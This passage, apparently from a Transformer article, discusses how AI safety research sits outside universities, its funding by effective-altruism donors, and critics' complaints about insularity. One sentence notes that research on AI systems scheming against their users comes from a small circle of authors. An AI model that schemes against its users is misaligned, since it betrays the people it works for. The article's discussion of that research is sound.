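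The field no longer focuses on theory, but it remains distant from universities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Students are now keen, but much of the training still takes place outside universities, and a small group of donors funds a good deal of it. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also Transformer's main funder.

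Transformer acknowledges that this arrangement is fast. Researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years don't want to wait months for a journal, and people who know each other can start work immediately. But ideas get less criticism from outsiders. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with earlier academic work. Others warn that most papers on whether AI systems scheme against their users come from a small group of authors who know each other and may see what they expect to see.

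These complaints are about experimenters. Critics once made much the same complaint about MIRI, and its focus on logic would have been an easy explanation. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they were too busy, or that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
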